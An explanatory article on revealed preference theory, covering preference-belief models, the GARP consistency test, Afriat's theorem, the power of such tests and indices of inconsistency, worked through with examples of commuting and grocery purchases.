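# Learning preferences from consistent behaviour and using them to test new behaviour

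## Choices, preferences and beliefs: the basic ideas

Economists and decision theorists often infer what people want from what they choose. This method, called revealed preference theory, starts from the inference that someone who chooses one option when another was available presumably likes the first at least as much. Enough of these inferences may produce a ranking of the options, and sometimes an estimate of what the person believes. The person can then use the ranking to decide whether to adopt a new routine. Most of the theory concerns shoppers and prices, but the same reasoning applies to other repeated choices.

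Suppose Nora owns a bicycle and lives next to a bus stop. Over twenty mornings, she takes the bus to work fourteen times and cycles six times. She may like the bus better, but that alone would not explain the six bicycle rides. She might instead prefer cycling but take the bus when she expects rain. Her bicycle might have had a flat tyre for a week, leaving her no choice on those days. Or she might take the bus out of habit, without comparing the two.

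### The terms

A record is a finite list of observed choices, each with the options that were available. For example, one entry might be that on Monday a person could take the bus or cycle, and took the bus. The available options matter as much as the choice, because if the bicycle had a flat tyre, an observer couldn't infer from the bus ride whether the person prefers the bus to cycling.

A preference relation ranks options by whether one is at least as good as another. If Nora finds the bus at least as good as the bicycle, and not the reverse, she strictly prefers the bus. If she finds each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes two requirements that economists usually add, along with doubts about them. Completeness means the person can compare any two options. Transitivity means if A is at least as good as B,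 and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Real people can violate both. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best need not rank the other four, so her preferences may be incomplete. Someone who faces a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, will be indifferent between neighbouring cups but still care a good deal about the difference between the first and the final cup, which violates transitivity.

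A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for better options. Nora's might assign 6 to the bus and 2 to walking. As long as she knows exactly what each option will bring, only the order of the numbers matters, so 600 and 3 would work just as well.

Nora usually has to choose between cycling and taking the bus without knowing whether it will rain. A belief is the probability a person attaches to some way the world might be, such as a 60% chance of rain. Expected utility is the average of the possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a dry bicycle ride has a utility of 10, a wet one 0, and the bus 6 in any weather. At a 60% chance of rain, cycling has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so the bus is better. At a 20% chance, cycling has an expected utility of 8, so cycling is better. The spacing of the utilities now matters as well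 as their order. Squaring them gives 100, 0 and 36, which ranks the outcomes the same way, but at a 60% chance of rain cycling would then have an expected utility of 40 against 36 for the bus, and Nora would cycle.

A behaviour is a rule that fixes what a person does in each situation. "Take the bus when the chance of rain is above 40%, otherwise cycle" is a behaviour. With utilities of 10, 0 and 6, it maximises expected utility. The rule applies to future mornings as well as the twenty in the record.

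### How revealed preference theory began

By the 1930s economists had mostly stopped treating utility as a measurable quantity of satisfaction and worked with rankings instead. The American economist Paul Samuelson thought they had not gone far enough. He opened a 1938 paper by complaining that much of even the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He argued that if nobody can observe utility by introspection, many will doubt that anybody can observe the rankings either. He wanted a theory of demand that used only what an observer could see people choose. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he also had a practical aim, which was to find out whether an economist could tell from a consumer's choices that a change in prices had left the consumer better off.

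One option is revealed preferred to another if a person chose it when the other was affordable. A shopper who spends £10 on bread and cheese when fish would have cost £9 reveals a preference for the bread and cheese. Under the 1938 theory, a shopper who reveals a preference for one basket over another should not reveal the opposite on another day. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) describes how Hendrik Houthakker extended this rule in 1950 to chains of choices, in which the contradiction appears only after several intermediate baskets, and showed that no stronger test of utility maximisation was possible.

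Both men assumed that the economist could see the consumer's whole demand function, meaning what the consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income. Nobody has such data, so in 1967 Sydney Afriat started from a finite list of purchases instead. A utility function rationalises a record of purchases if every recorded choice maximises it among the options available. Afriat proved that such a function exists exactly when the record satisfies a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's condition. In 1982, Hal Varian made the argument easier to follow, supplied a fast way to test the condition on real data, and gave it its current name, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

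Afriat's result works in both directions. It is easy to see that a consumer who maximises utility will pass the test. More surprisingly, any record that passes can be fitted by a well-behaved utility function. GARP is therefore the only consequence of utility maximisation for data of this kind, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) put it in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. An economist who has checked for GARP doesn't need to check anything else unless she wants to assume something more specific about the consumer's tastes.

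Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, points out that revealed preference theory was meant to rid economics of utility but ended up producing tools for building utility functions out of choices. It also split into several versions. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes it as a broad framework containing a number of sharply different theories.

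### Two readings of "preference"

The word "preference" can mean either a pattern in choices or a state of mind that helps to cause them. In the first sense, "Nora prefers the bus to the car" means that she would take the bus when she could have taken the car, and the utility function compactly describes many such facts. In the second sense, her choices are evidence of her preference.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the first view behaviourism and the second mentalism. They compare preferences, as mentalists understand them, to electrons, which are real although nobody sees them directly. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, takes an intermediate position, which keeps an essentially behavioural reading of preference but allows the agent's beliefs into the description of the options. Philosophers and economists still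 disagree about which reading is right, but the definitions above and the calculations are the same on either.

### What a preference-belief model is for

A preference-belief model is a utility function together with probabilities, chosen so that maximising expected utility reproduces a given behaviour. The term is not standard, but the idea is ordinary decision theory. Dietrich and List illustrate it with the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes that Starbucks has it and his office does not. Both the desire and the belief are needed to explain the trip.

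The simplest use of such a model is to summarise what someone has done. Suppose Nora believed the forecast, which gave a 20% chance of rain on each of her six cycling mornings and 60% on each of her fourteen bus mornings. A dry ride is still worth 10 and a wet one 0, though these two numbers only set the scale. Cycling was then worth 8 on the six mornings and 4 on the fourteen. Since she cycled on the six and took the bus on the fourteen, the bus must be worth at least 4 and at most 8. A single model accounts for all twenty mornings, including the six that looked like exceptions.

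Twenty mornings with only two different forecasts don't determine the exact number for the bus, which could be anything from 4 to 8. If Nora had stated her full rule, including the switch at 40%, the number would have to be exactly 6.

The same looseness affects the model's second use, predicting choices in new situations. Beck describes the usual procedure in economics, which is to assume a family of utility functions, estimate which of them fits the observed choices, then work out what that function would pick from a new set of options. At a 10% chance of rain, cycling is worth 9, which is more than any value for the bus that fits Nora's past choices, so we can predict that she will cycle. At 40%, cycling is worth 6, and her past choices are consistent with her picking either option. Economists who study purchases also get a range rather than a single number. The range can be narrow enough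 to be useful. *How Revealing is Revealed Preference?* (Blundell, 2005) reports tight bounds on how demand responds to price changes and finds that they work well in practice.

Prediction also depends on getting the beliefs right. In Beck's example, Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste, believing it is avocado cream. "Sam chose the wasabi" accurately describes what happened but is useless for predicting what Sam will order next time. The same problem arises with Nora. If she thinks the forecasters are too optimistic, and reads their 20% as 50% and their 60% as 90%, then cycling was worth 5 and 1 on the two kinds of morning, and the bus is worth somewhere between 1 and 5. An observer should then infer different preferences from the same choices.

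The third use is to judge a proposed behaviour. Nora is thinking of buying a monthly pass and taking the bus every day. In the earlier model, where she trusts the forecast, this would make no difference on the fourteen rainier mornings. On each of the other six, she would give up a ride worth 8 for a bus trip worth between 4 and 8. Over twenty mornings she would lose between 0 and 24 points, or 12 if the bus is worth 6. The new habit could not score higher than her present behaviour, because the utilities were chosen to make that behaviour the best. The size of the loss is still useful, because she can compare it with the money she would save on fares once she has some idea of what that money is worth to her on the same scale. Blundell also reports bounds of this kind, on how much a change in prices or taxes costs the consumer.

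Using the fitted utility function to judge Nora's choices requires assuming that a higher number means something better for her. Summarising or predicting her choices doesn't require this assumption. A model could forecast a smoker's purchases perfectly without showing whether smoking is good for the smoker, or even whether the smoker would endorse it on reflection.

### Why consistency matters

All of this assumes that some ranking fits the record. Suppose that Nora also has a car, and that on each of three mornings with the same forecast, a different one of her three ways to work is unavailable. She chooses the bus over the car, the car over the bicycle, and the bicycle over the bus. If each choice reflects a strict preference, no set of numbers can fit all three, because the number for the bus would have to be higher than the number for the car, the car's higher than the bicycle's, and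 the bicycle's higher than the bus's.

The record doesn't show which option she would choose on a fourth morning when the bus, the car and the bicycle are all available, because for each one there is another that she ranks above it. An observer could discard one of the three choices as a mistake, but the top option would depend on which choice was discarded. Without the first choice it is the car, without the second the bicycle, and without the third the bus. Any judgement of a new routine would also depend on which choice was discarded.

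An old argument holds that preferences like these are also bad for the person who has them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to exchange a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with A again and 30 cents less. Critics reply that the argument assumes she combines her preferences for stamps and money in one particular way, which she might not do. They may well be right, but it would still be difficult to fit a model to her choices.

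Some inconsistencies disappear when the observer describes the options more carefully. Nora's choices of the bus on Monday and her bicycle on Tuesday look contradictory until the description includes the weather forecast. Beck discusses a similar example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which a woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next to stay calm for an important meeting. "Tea before a meeting" and "tea on a quiet day" are different options, so she can rank them differently. But it is easy to add too much detail. If the observer treats every morning as a separate option, no choice can contradict another, and the record no longer supports any prediction about tomorrow.

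Indifference is another, even easier way to explain any set of choices. Someone who does not care how she gets to work could produce any record of choices, and Dziewulski and colleagues note that a utility function that gives every option the same number rationalises every set of data. To get a test that a record can fail, economists have to rule out such complete indifference, and with purchases they usually do it by assuming that people like having more. A shopper who passes over a strictly cheaper basket could have bought that basket and a little extra. If she likes having more, she must strictly prefer what she bought to the cheaper basket.

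## Testing whether a set of choices is consistent

The inconsistency in Nora's choices among three ways to work was easy to spot. Inconsistencies are harder to spot in a long list of purchases, where prices and spending change between shopping trips, so economists use a fixed procedure to find them.

Suppose Nora buys rice and lentils by weight. On her first trip both cost £1 a kilogram, and she bought 6 kg of rice and 4 kg of lentils. With rice written first, the prices were (1,1) and she chose bundle A = (6,4). On her second trip, at prices (1,2), she chose B = (4,3). On her third, at prices (2,1), she chose C = (2,5).

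She spent £10, £10 and £9. The procedure treats the amount she spent on each trip as her budget, so an observer doesn't need to know how much money she was carrying.

### The procedure

The first step is to calculate what each bundle would have cost at each trip's prices. For example, bundle C would have cost 2 × £1 + 5 × £2 = £12 at prices (1,2).

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of A (6,4) | Cost of B (4,3) | Cost of C (2,5) |
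|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | A | £10 | £7 | £7 |
| (1,2) | B | £14 | £10 | £12 |
| (2,1) | C | £16 | £11 | £9 |

The second step is to compare the costs within each row. The bundle Nora bought is directly revealed preferred to any bundle that would have cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred to any that would have cost less. In the first row, B and C each cost £7 when she spent £10, so A is strictly revealed preferred to both. In the second row, A and C both cost more than the £10 she spent, so her choice reveals no preference for B over either. The third row also reveals no preference, since A and B both cost more than £9.

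The third step is to join these comparisons into chains, and the fourth is to look for chains that contradict a purchase. Nora's record has no chains to join, because B and C are not revealed preferred to anything. It also has no contradictions, because although A is revealed preferred to B and C, she could not afford A on either of the trips when she bought something else. Her record therefore satisfies GARP, but it does not rank B and C against each other.

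Another shopper, Omar, shows why the chains matter. He chooses among rice, lentils and chickpeas, and on each of three trips he spends £2 on a kilogram of one of them. When rice costs £2, lentils £1 and chickpeas £3, he buys rice. When rice costs £3, lentils £2 and chickpeas £1, he buys lentils. When rice costs £1, lentils £3 and chickpeas £2, he buys chickpeas. Each time, exactly one of the other foods was cheaper, so he has revealed that he prefers rice to lentils, lentils to chickpeas, and chickpeas to rice. The three purchases together are inconsistent, although any two of them are consistent.

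Such circles are too hard to find by eye among hundreds of purchases. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to test purchases without assuming a particular formula for utility. He suggested finding the chains with Warshall's algorithm, a method from computer science, as Crawford and De Rock (2013) explain in *Empirical Revealed Preference*. The algorithm starts with a table that has a row and a column for every bundle, and a mark wherever the row's bundle is directly revealed preferred to the column's. It then tries each bundle as a middle link. If the table shows that X is preferred to the middle link and the middle link is preferred to Y, the algorithm marks X as preferred to Y. After it has tried every bundle, the table contains every preference that a chain of any length can reveal.

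For Omar, taking rice as the middle link puts chickpeas above lentils, taking lentils puts rice above chickpeas, and taking chickpeas puts lentils above rice. The observer then checks each mark against the prices. Omar's choices violate GARP because lentils are marked above rice, yet lentils were strictly cheaper on the trip when he bought rice.

The number of steps in Warshall's algorithm grows with the cube of the number of purchases. In *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma give a faster method, whose steps grow with the square. For a thousand purchases, it takes roughly a million steps instead of a billion. The method sorts the bundles into groups whose members can all be reached from one another through revealed preferences, then looks for a strict preference inside a group.

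### The weak, strong and generalised axioms

Economists use three versions of the consistency condition, which differ in whether they check chains and whether they allow ties.

The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) is Samuelson's original rule. If X is directly revealed preferred to a different bundle Y, then X must have been too expensive when the person bought Y. Omar's choices satisfy WARP because it only compares purchases two at a time.

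Houthakker's strong axiom (SARP) extends the same rule to cases where X is revealed preferred to Y through a chain of choices of any length, and Omar's choices violate it.

GARP also covers chains, but it is more lenient about ties. If X is revealed preferred to Y, directly or through a chain, then X may have cost the same as Y when the person bought Y, but not less. Suppose Nora went back at prices (1,1), spent £10 again, and this time bought (5,5). She could have afforded (5,5) on the first trip and (6,4) on the new one, so each is revealed preferred to the other. This violates WARP and SARP but not GARP, since she may like the two bundles equally and have picked between them arbitrarily.

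The choice between SARP and GARP depends on whether the observer wants to allow several equally good bundles. A record satisfies SARP exactly when it fits a utility function with a single best bundle for every budget. Dziewulski and colleagues trace this result to Matzkin and Richter and to Lee and Wong. Nora's original three purchases satisfy all three axioms.

Some economists, including Dziewulski and colleagues, use "weak axiom" for a different pairwise rule, which allows ties. With only two goods, that version is equivalent to GARP, so a shopper who buys only rice and lentils could not produce a circle like Omar's without also contradicting herself in some pair of purchases.

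With three or more goods, checking choices only in pairs is risky. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) show that choices satisfying only the weak axiom can be described by giving each pairwise choice its own "local" utility function. They find that if the person is not maximising a single utility function, Varian's methods for recovering preferences and judging welfare may not be informative enough. An observer who wants a single ranking to judge new behaviour should therefore also check chains of choices.

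### Afriat's theorem

The link between GARP and utility maximisation is only part of Afriat's theorem. The full version also shows how to build the utility function. For any finite list of purchases, these four conditions are equivalent, so if one holds, they all do:

1. Some utility function rationalises the record, and the person is never completely satisfied, in the sense that close to any bundle there is another that she likes better.
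2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. It is possible to give each bundle X a utility level U(X) and a positive multiplier λ(X) so that, for every pair of bundles X and Y,
 U(Y) ≤ U(X) + λ(X) × (cost of Y − cost of X),
 with both costs taken at the prices when the person bought X.
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the record.

In the inequalities of the third condition, the multiplier λ(X) is the utility of an extra pound when the person bought X. If Y would have cost £4 more than X, then Y can be better than X by at most the value of £4. If Y would have cost £3 less, it must be worse by at least the value of £3, because otherwise the person should have bought Y and spent the £3 on something else. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) describes the inequalities as fitting the data to the first-order conditions for an optimum, which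 are the equations that calculus gives for the best bundle on a budget.

Nora's three bundles produce six inequalities. With all the multipliers set to 1, they are:

- U(B) ≤ U(A) − 3 and U(C) ≤ U(A) − 3, from the trip when she bought A
- U(A) ≤ U(B) + 4 and U(C) ≤ U(B) + 2, from the trip when she bought B
- U(A) ≤ U(C) + 7 and U(B) ≤ U(C) + 2, from the trip when she bought C

Utility levels of 3 for A and 0 for both B and C satisfy all six.

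These numbers cover only the three bundles she bought. To get a utility for every other bundle, take r kilograms of rice and l kilograms of lentils, and write down the limit that each purchase puts on their utility:

- From A: 3 + (r + l − 10) = r + l − 7
- From B: 0 + (r + 2l − 10) = r + 2l − 10
- From C: 0 + (2r + l − 9) = 2r + l − 9

The utility function is the smallest of the three:

u(r, l) = min(r + l − 7, r + 2l − 10, 2r + l − 9)

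For bundle A the three expressions are 3, 4 and 7, so its utility is 3. For B they are 0, 0 and 2, and for C they are 0, 2 and 0, so both have a utility of 0, as they should.

This function rationalises the record. Any bundle that Nora could afford on her second trip cost at most £10 at prices (1,2), so r + 2l − 10 is at most 0. Utility is the smallest of the three expressions, so no affordable bundle has a utility above 0. B reaches 0, so nothing she could afford was better. The same argument works for A, where the maximum utility is 3, and for C, where it is 0. Extra rice or lentils raises all three expressions, so the function also fits the assumption that she likes having more.

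The hard part of the theorem is showing that suitable numbers exist whenever GARP holds. Dziewulski and colleagues give a short proof that also shows how to construct them. They sort the bundles into levels. A bundle is on the top level if no other bundle is strictly above it, on the second level if the longest chain above it has one bundle, and so on. A is on the top level, and B and C are on the second. They then work downwards, giving all the bundles on a level the same utility.

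Bundle A is on a higher level than bundle B. The inequality U(B) ≤ U(A) − 3λ(A) limits U(B), and a low enough U(B) will always satisfy it. The inequality U(A) ≤ U(B) + 4λ(B) limits how far U(A) can be above U(B). A must have been too expensive when Nora bought B, since otherwise B would have been revealed preferred to A and could not be on a lower level. The coefficient on λ(B), here 4, is therefore positive, so a large enough λ(B) will satisfy the inequality however low U(B) is.

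That leaves bundles on the same level, such as B and C. Their utilities are equal, so the inequalities hold as long as neither bundle was strictly cheaper when she bought the other. GARP guarantees this. If C had been strictly cheaper when she bought B, then either C would be on a lower level than B, or a chain would lead from C back up to B, which GARP forbids. This is the only step of the proof that requires GARP.

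For Nora, the recipe gives A a utility of 0 and a multiplier of 1, then gives B and C a utility of −3 each. The multipliers for B and C must be at least 3/4 and 3/7 respectively, but the recipe never uses a multiplier below 1, so it sets both to 1. Adding 3 to each utility gives A a utility of 3 and B and C a utility of 0.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) proves the same step by adding one purchase at a time and raising the newest multiplier until the inequalities hold. In a tie, where an earlier bundle would have cost exactly as much as the new one, the multiplier is multiplied by zero, so raising it has no effect. Sorting the bundles into levels avoids this problem.

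When a record violates GARP, no numbers can satisfy the inequalities. Suppose Nora had bought (2,4) at prices (1,2) and (4,1) at prices (2,1), each time buying more of the more expensive food. On the first of these trips she spent £10, when (4,1) would have cost £6. On the second she spent £9, when (2,4) would have cost £8. The inequalities would then require each bundle to have a lower utility than the other.

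### Many utility functions fit

The solution 3, 0, 0 ranks B and C equally, but Nora's purchases do not show that she is indifferent between them. Levels of 4, 1 and 0 for A, B and C also satisfy all six inequalities but rank B above C, and levels of 4, 0 and 1 satisfy them but rank C above B. Each set leads to a utility function that rationalises the record. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) states the general rule that if no chain of revealed preferences puts one bundle above another, some preference that fits the data ranks the second above the first. An observer can therefore be confident that Nora prefers A to both B and C, but should not use the fitted function to rank B and C.

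The function also makes Nora indifferent between bundles when she may have clear preferences. At prices (1,1) with £10 to spend, every bundle on her budget line from (2,8) to (7,3) has a utility of 3, the same as the (6,4) she bought. The function therefore rationalises her purchase only in the sense that nothing affordable was better. Because her record satisfies SARP, there is also a smoothly curved utility function for which (6,4) was the only best choice. Her three purchases aren't enough to determine which function is closer to her actual preferences.

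We also cannot tell from purchases like these whether a person's utility function is concave. A function is concave if a mixture of two bundles always has at least the average of their utilities, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture. Since the first condition in Afriat's theorem implies the fourth, any record that fits some never-satisfied consumer also fits one with a concave utility function. Crawford and De Rock conclude that concavity has no testable implications.

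For example, suppose a shopper's utility from r kg of rice and l kg of lentils is r² + l², which is not concave. He values 10 kg of either food at 100, but 5 kg of each at only 50. He therefore always spends his whole budget on whichever food is cheaper, and picks one of them when the prices are equal. A shopper with the concave utility r + l could make exactly the same purchases. The two value mixtures differently, but the first shopper never buys a mixture at any prices. To tell them apart, an observer would have to offer a choice outside the market, such as 9 kg of rice or 5 kg of each food. The first shopper would take the rice, and the second would take the mixture.

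### The power of the test

A record can also pass because it had little chance of failing. Suppose Nora's income doubles while prices stay the same. She can still afford everything she could before. If she spends all her money, her new purchase may be revealed preferred to her old one, but never the reverse, so the two purchases can't contradict each other whatever she buys.

The same holds whenever one budget line lies entirely inside another. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) compares pairs of budgets. If the two lines do not cross, no choices can violate GARP. If they meet only at a corner, violations are possible but very unlikely. If they cross in the middle, the test can still miss inconsistent people who choose bundles far from the crossing. The paper also mentions a warning by Blundell, Browning and Crawford that tests on annual household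 data may be weak, because incomes grow from year to year while relative prices stay fairly stable.

To measure power, an observer needs to know how an inconsistent person would choose, and people can be inconsistent in many ways. The usual answer comes from the economist Gary Becker, who asked in 1962 how much of demand theory depends on consumers being rational. Some of his hypothetical consumers stuck to what they had bought before. Others picked a point on their budget line at random, with every point equally likely. He concluded that the market as a whole would still buy less of a good when its price rose.

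In *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, Peck (2004) uses a spreadsheet to simulate the random consumers. Each has an income of 100 and picks a random point on the budget line. When the price of one good falls from 2 to 1, 4 of the 14 consumers whose purchases Peck lists buy less of it, but average purchases across the whole group rise from about 23 units to about 43. The chosen points are on average near the middle of the line, so the group spends about half its money on each good. A single consumer whose utility was the product of the two quantities would also spend half on each.

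Average purchases can look perfectly consistent even if every person in the group is choosing at random. This reassured Becker, who was interested in markets, but for anyone trying to learn what a particular person wants, it is a reason not to pool data from different people.

*Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (Moscati and Tubaro, 2011) traces how economists later used Becker's random consumer to assess the theory of rational choice as well as to defend it. *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) made the random consumer the standard benchmark for power, which is the probability that someone choosing at random would violate GARP on the budgets in question.

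The benchmark is easy to calculate for Nora. The budget line from her first trip lies outside the other two, except where it touches one of them at a corner, so only her second and third budgets can produce a contradiction. Their lines cross at about 2.67 kg of rice. She would contradict herself only by buying less than that on the second trip, when she could have bought up to 10 kg, and more than that on the third, when she could have bought up to 4.5 kg. A random chooser has a 27% chance of doing the first and a 41% chance of doing the second, so the chance of both is about 11%.

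Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that Nora has consistent preferences. Suppose an observer initially thinks she is equally likely to be maximising a utility function or choosing at random. A maximiser always passes and a random chooser passes 89% of the time, so seeing her pass should raise the observer's probability that she is a maximiser only from 50% to 53%.

Experiments can do much better, because the experimenter chooses the budgets. Andreoni and colleagues calculate Bronars's benchmark for two of them. In the first, people divided money between themselves and someone else, and the cost of giving varied. Random choosers would have violated GARP 75% of the time, while 9% of participants did. In the second, people traded off the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. Random choosers would have violated GARP 91% of the time, while 44% of participants did. For an observer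 who starts from the same 50%, a pass would raise the probability that a participant is a maximiser to 80% in the first experiment and about 92% in the second.

Failure rates are hard to compare across experiments without such figures. Andreoni and colleagues report that 57% of subjects violated GARP in an experiment by Sippel with ten budgets and eight goods, compared with 30% in an experiment by Février and Visser with five budgets and six kinds of orange juice. The second group may have been more consistent, or may just have had fewer chances to contradict itself.

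Bronars's benchmark also has weaknesses, one of which is that its results depend on how "random" is defined. Bronars proposed two other versions, one of which centres the random choices on what people actually bought, and under these the power of the experiment on giving drops from 75% to 59% or 44%. Real choices also tend to cluster, so Andreoni and colleagues suggest building imaginary participants by drawing each choice from those that real participants made on the same budget. In their small example with two people and two budgets, uniformly random choosers would violate GARP about 12% of the time, while the imaginary participants would violate it 25% of the time or never, depending on what the two real people had chosen.

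Another approach does not use random choosers. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) describes an index by Andreoni and colleagues based on the smallest change in the budgets that would create a violation. If the change is small, the test was sensitive. If all three of Nora's budgets grew by the same percentage while her purchases stayed the same, the first contradiction would appear at about 22%, when she could have afforded B on the trip when she bought C, and C on the trip when she bought B.

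The best way to strengthen a weak test is to add a budget line that passes through a bundle the person has already bought. Peck explains why this is more demanding than an ordinary price change. Suppose rice goes up to £2 while lentils stay at £1, and Nora has £16 to spend, just enough for her old bundle of (6,4). If she buys more than 6 kg of rice, she contradicts her first purchase, because she could still have afforded (6,4), and her new bundle would have cost less than the £10 she spent on the first trip. Since £16 buys up to 8 kg of rice, a random choice would contradict the first purchase a quarter of the time, which makes this one extra purchase a stronger test than her original three together.

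### What a pass or a failure shows

Nora's three purchases satisfy GARP, but her later ones might not. Gauthier and colleagues compare a shopper whose ten purchases satisfy GARP to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing. They prove that enough purchases on randomly drawn budgets will reveal, with any desired probability, anyone who departs from utility maximisation by more than a chosen amount. Calculating how many purchases are enough requires knowing how sharply the person's purchases can respond to prices, which they admit may be hard to find out.

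Someone who buys the same bundle on every trip satisfies GARP at any prices, however many purchases an observer collects, because the record contains only one bundle. She passes whether she loves that bundle or stopped looking at the alternatives years ago.

Passing also doesn't show that what the person wants is good for her or anyone else. Andrews (2026) makes this point about language models in *Revealed Rationality*. He proposes testing them with GARP on invented shopping problems, which are easy to produce in large numbers, but warns that a model could satisfy every such axiom and still have a terrible objective.

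A failure needs interpretation too. The person's tastes may have changed between purchases, someone may have recorded a price wrongly, or the goods may come only in whole units. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, a consumer buys one unit of the first good when the prices are 3 and 2, and one unit of the second when they are 2 and 3. Both times the other good was cheaper, which violates GARP. But suppose she only cares about how many items she gets. She could afford just one item each time and had no use for the change, so she did as well as she could. The violation would indicate inconsistency only if she could have spent the change on something she wanted.

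GARP also doesn't measure how serious a violation is. If Nora had made a thousand purchases and two of them contradicted each other by a penny, her record would fail the test, just as if she had wasted half her money on every trip.

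## Measuring how inconsistent the choices are

Long records of choices usually violate GARP somewhere, so economists have proposed several indices to measure the size of the violations. Which of two people counts as more consistent can depend on the index used.

### Four indices

Suppose Ravi buys rice and lentils on two trips. At prices (1,2) he buys (2,4), and at prices (2,1) he buys (4,2). Each time he spends £10, though the other bundle would have cost £8. He has therefore revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other.

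The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in the early 1970s, runs from 0 to 1. It is the largest fraction of each budget that an observer can keep without any violations of GARP. The observer multiplies every budget by the same fraction and counts a chosen bundle as revealed preferred only to bundles that cost no more than the reduced budget. If Ravi's budgets shrink to £9, the £8 bundles are still strictly cheaper, so the contradiction remains. At £8, neither bundle is strictly cheaper than the reduced budget, so the contradiction disappears and Ravi's CCEI is 0.8. For a longer record, a computer runs the GARP test at different fractions, raising the fraction after a pass and lowering it after a failure, until it has a close estimate of the CCEI.

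The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of the choices that are consistent with one another. Each of Ravi's two purchases is consistent by itself, but the two together are not, so his index is 0.5.

The money pump index measures how much a trader could earn from the inconsistency. A trader who could buy at either trip's prices would get each bundle for £8 and sell it to Ravi for the £10 he pays, making £4 on sales of £20. The index is the profit divided by the sales, 4/20, or 0.2. When a record contains many circles of preference, economists usually take the mean or median across them.

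The minimum cost index is the smallest total cost difference among the revealed preferences that must be removed to leave no circles, divided by total spending. The cost difference is between what the person chose and what they could have bought instead. Removing either of Ravi's two revealed preferences breaks the circle, and each has a cost difference of £2, so his index is 2/20, or 0.1.

Tess makes the same first purchase as Ravi but buys (4,1) on her second trip. She spends £10 on the first trip, when (4,1) would have cost £6, and £9 on the second, when her first bundle would have cost £8.

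| Index | Ravi | Tess | A consistent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Houtman-Maks | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Money pump | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Minimum cost | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

Tess is more consistent than Ravi according to the CCEI and the minimum cost index, but less consistent according to the money pump. The first two depend on the weakest link in her circle, the second trip, where she passed up a saving of only £1. The money pump also includes the £4 she passed up on the first trip.

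### What a score means

Economists often describe a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20% of one's income. In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) objects that waste only makes sense relative to a goal the person could have reached for less money. That goal can't be the utility she was maximising, because no utility function fits her choices. It also can't be simply getting the same bundles for less, because the possible saving can differ from the waste the CCEI implies. Tess could have saved £5 out of £19, or 26%, by swapping her two purchases between the trips, but her CCEI implies 11%.

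Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, give a more careful interpretation, which Echenique accepts. If a reasonable utility function ranks (4,2) at least as high as (2,4), Ravi could have done as well on his first trip for £8 instead of £10. If it ranks them the other way, the same is true of his second trip. So whatever his tastes, he could have spent at least 20% less on at least one trip and done as well. With some utility functions, he could not have saved more than 20% on either trip. One example is the smaller of r + 2l and 2r + l, where r and l are the kilograms of rice and lentils. It gives both bundles a utility of 8, and at either trip's prices the cheapest way to reach 8 costs £8.

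A single bad choice can produce a low CCEI. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Over ten trips, Alice follows the first set nine times and the second once, while Bob alternates. Both have a CCEI of 0.8, although Alice chooses more consistently. The Houtman-Maks index distinguishes them because nine of Alice's choices are consistent with one another, but only five of Bob's are.

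Ties also cause problems. If Tess had bought (3.5,1) on her second trip, she would have spent £8, exactly what (2,4) would have cost. This still violates GARP, because (3.5,1) would have cost only £5.50 on the day she spent £10 on (2,4). Yet her CCEI would be 1, since any cut in the second budget, however small, removes the contradiction. Her money pump index would be 0.25, but it would drop to zero if she had bought a gram less rice. Andrews considers such jumps a flaw in the money pump index, and proves that drawing prices at random makes ties so unlikely that ignoring them in the CCEI is safe.

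The best index depends on the data and the question. The CCEI suits purchases with known prices, and it is widely used, which helps when comparing results with published ones. The money pump index suits cases where someone might exploit the inconsistency, but it is hard to calculate. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) notes that 25 purchases allow more than a trillion possible circles of ten purchases each, and proposes estimating the average from a random sample. The minimum cost index is useful when both the number and the size of the contradictions matter.

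The Houtman-Maks index doesn't need prices. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) adopts it for survey choices, where there is no natural way to shrink a budget. It also works for Nora's circle of choices among the bus, the car and the bicycle, where an observer can keep two of the three choices. But the index gives a contradiction worth a penny the same weight as one worth half the budget.

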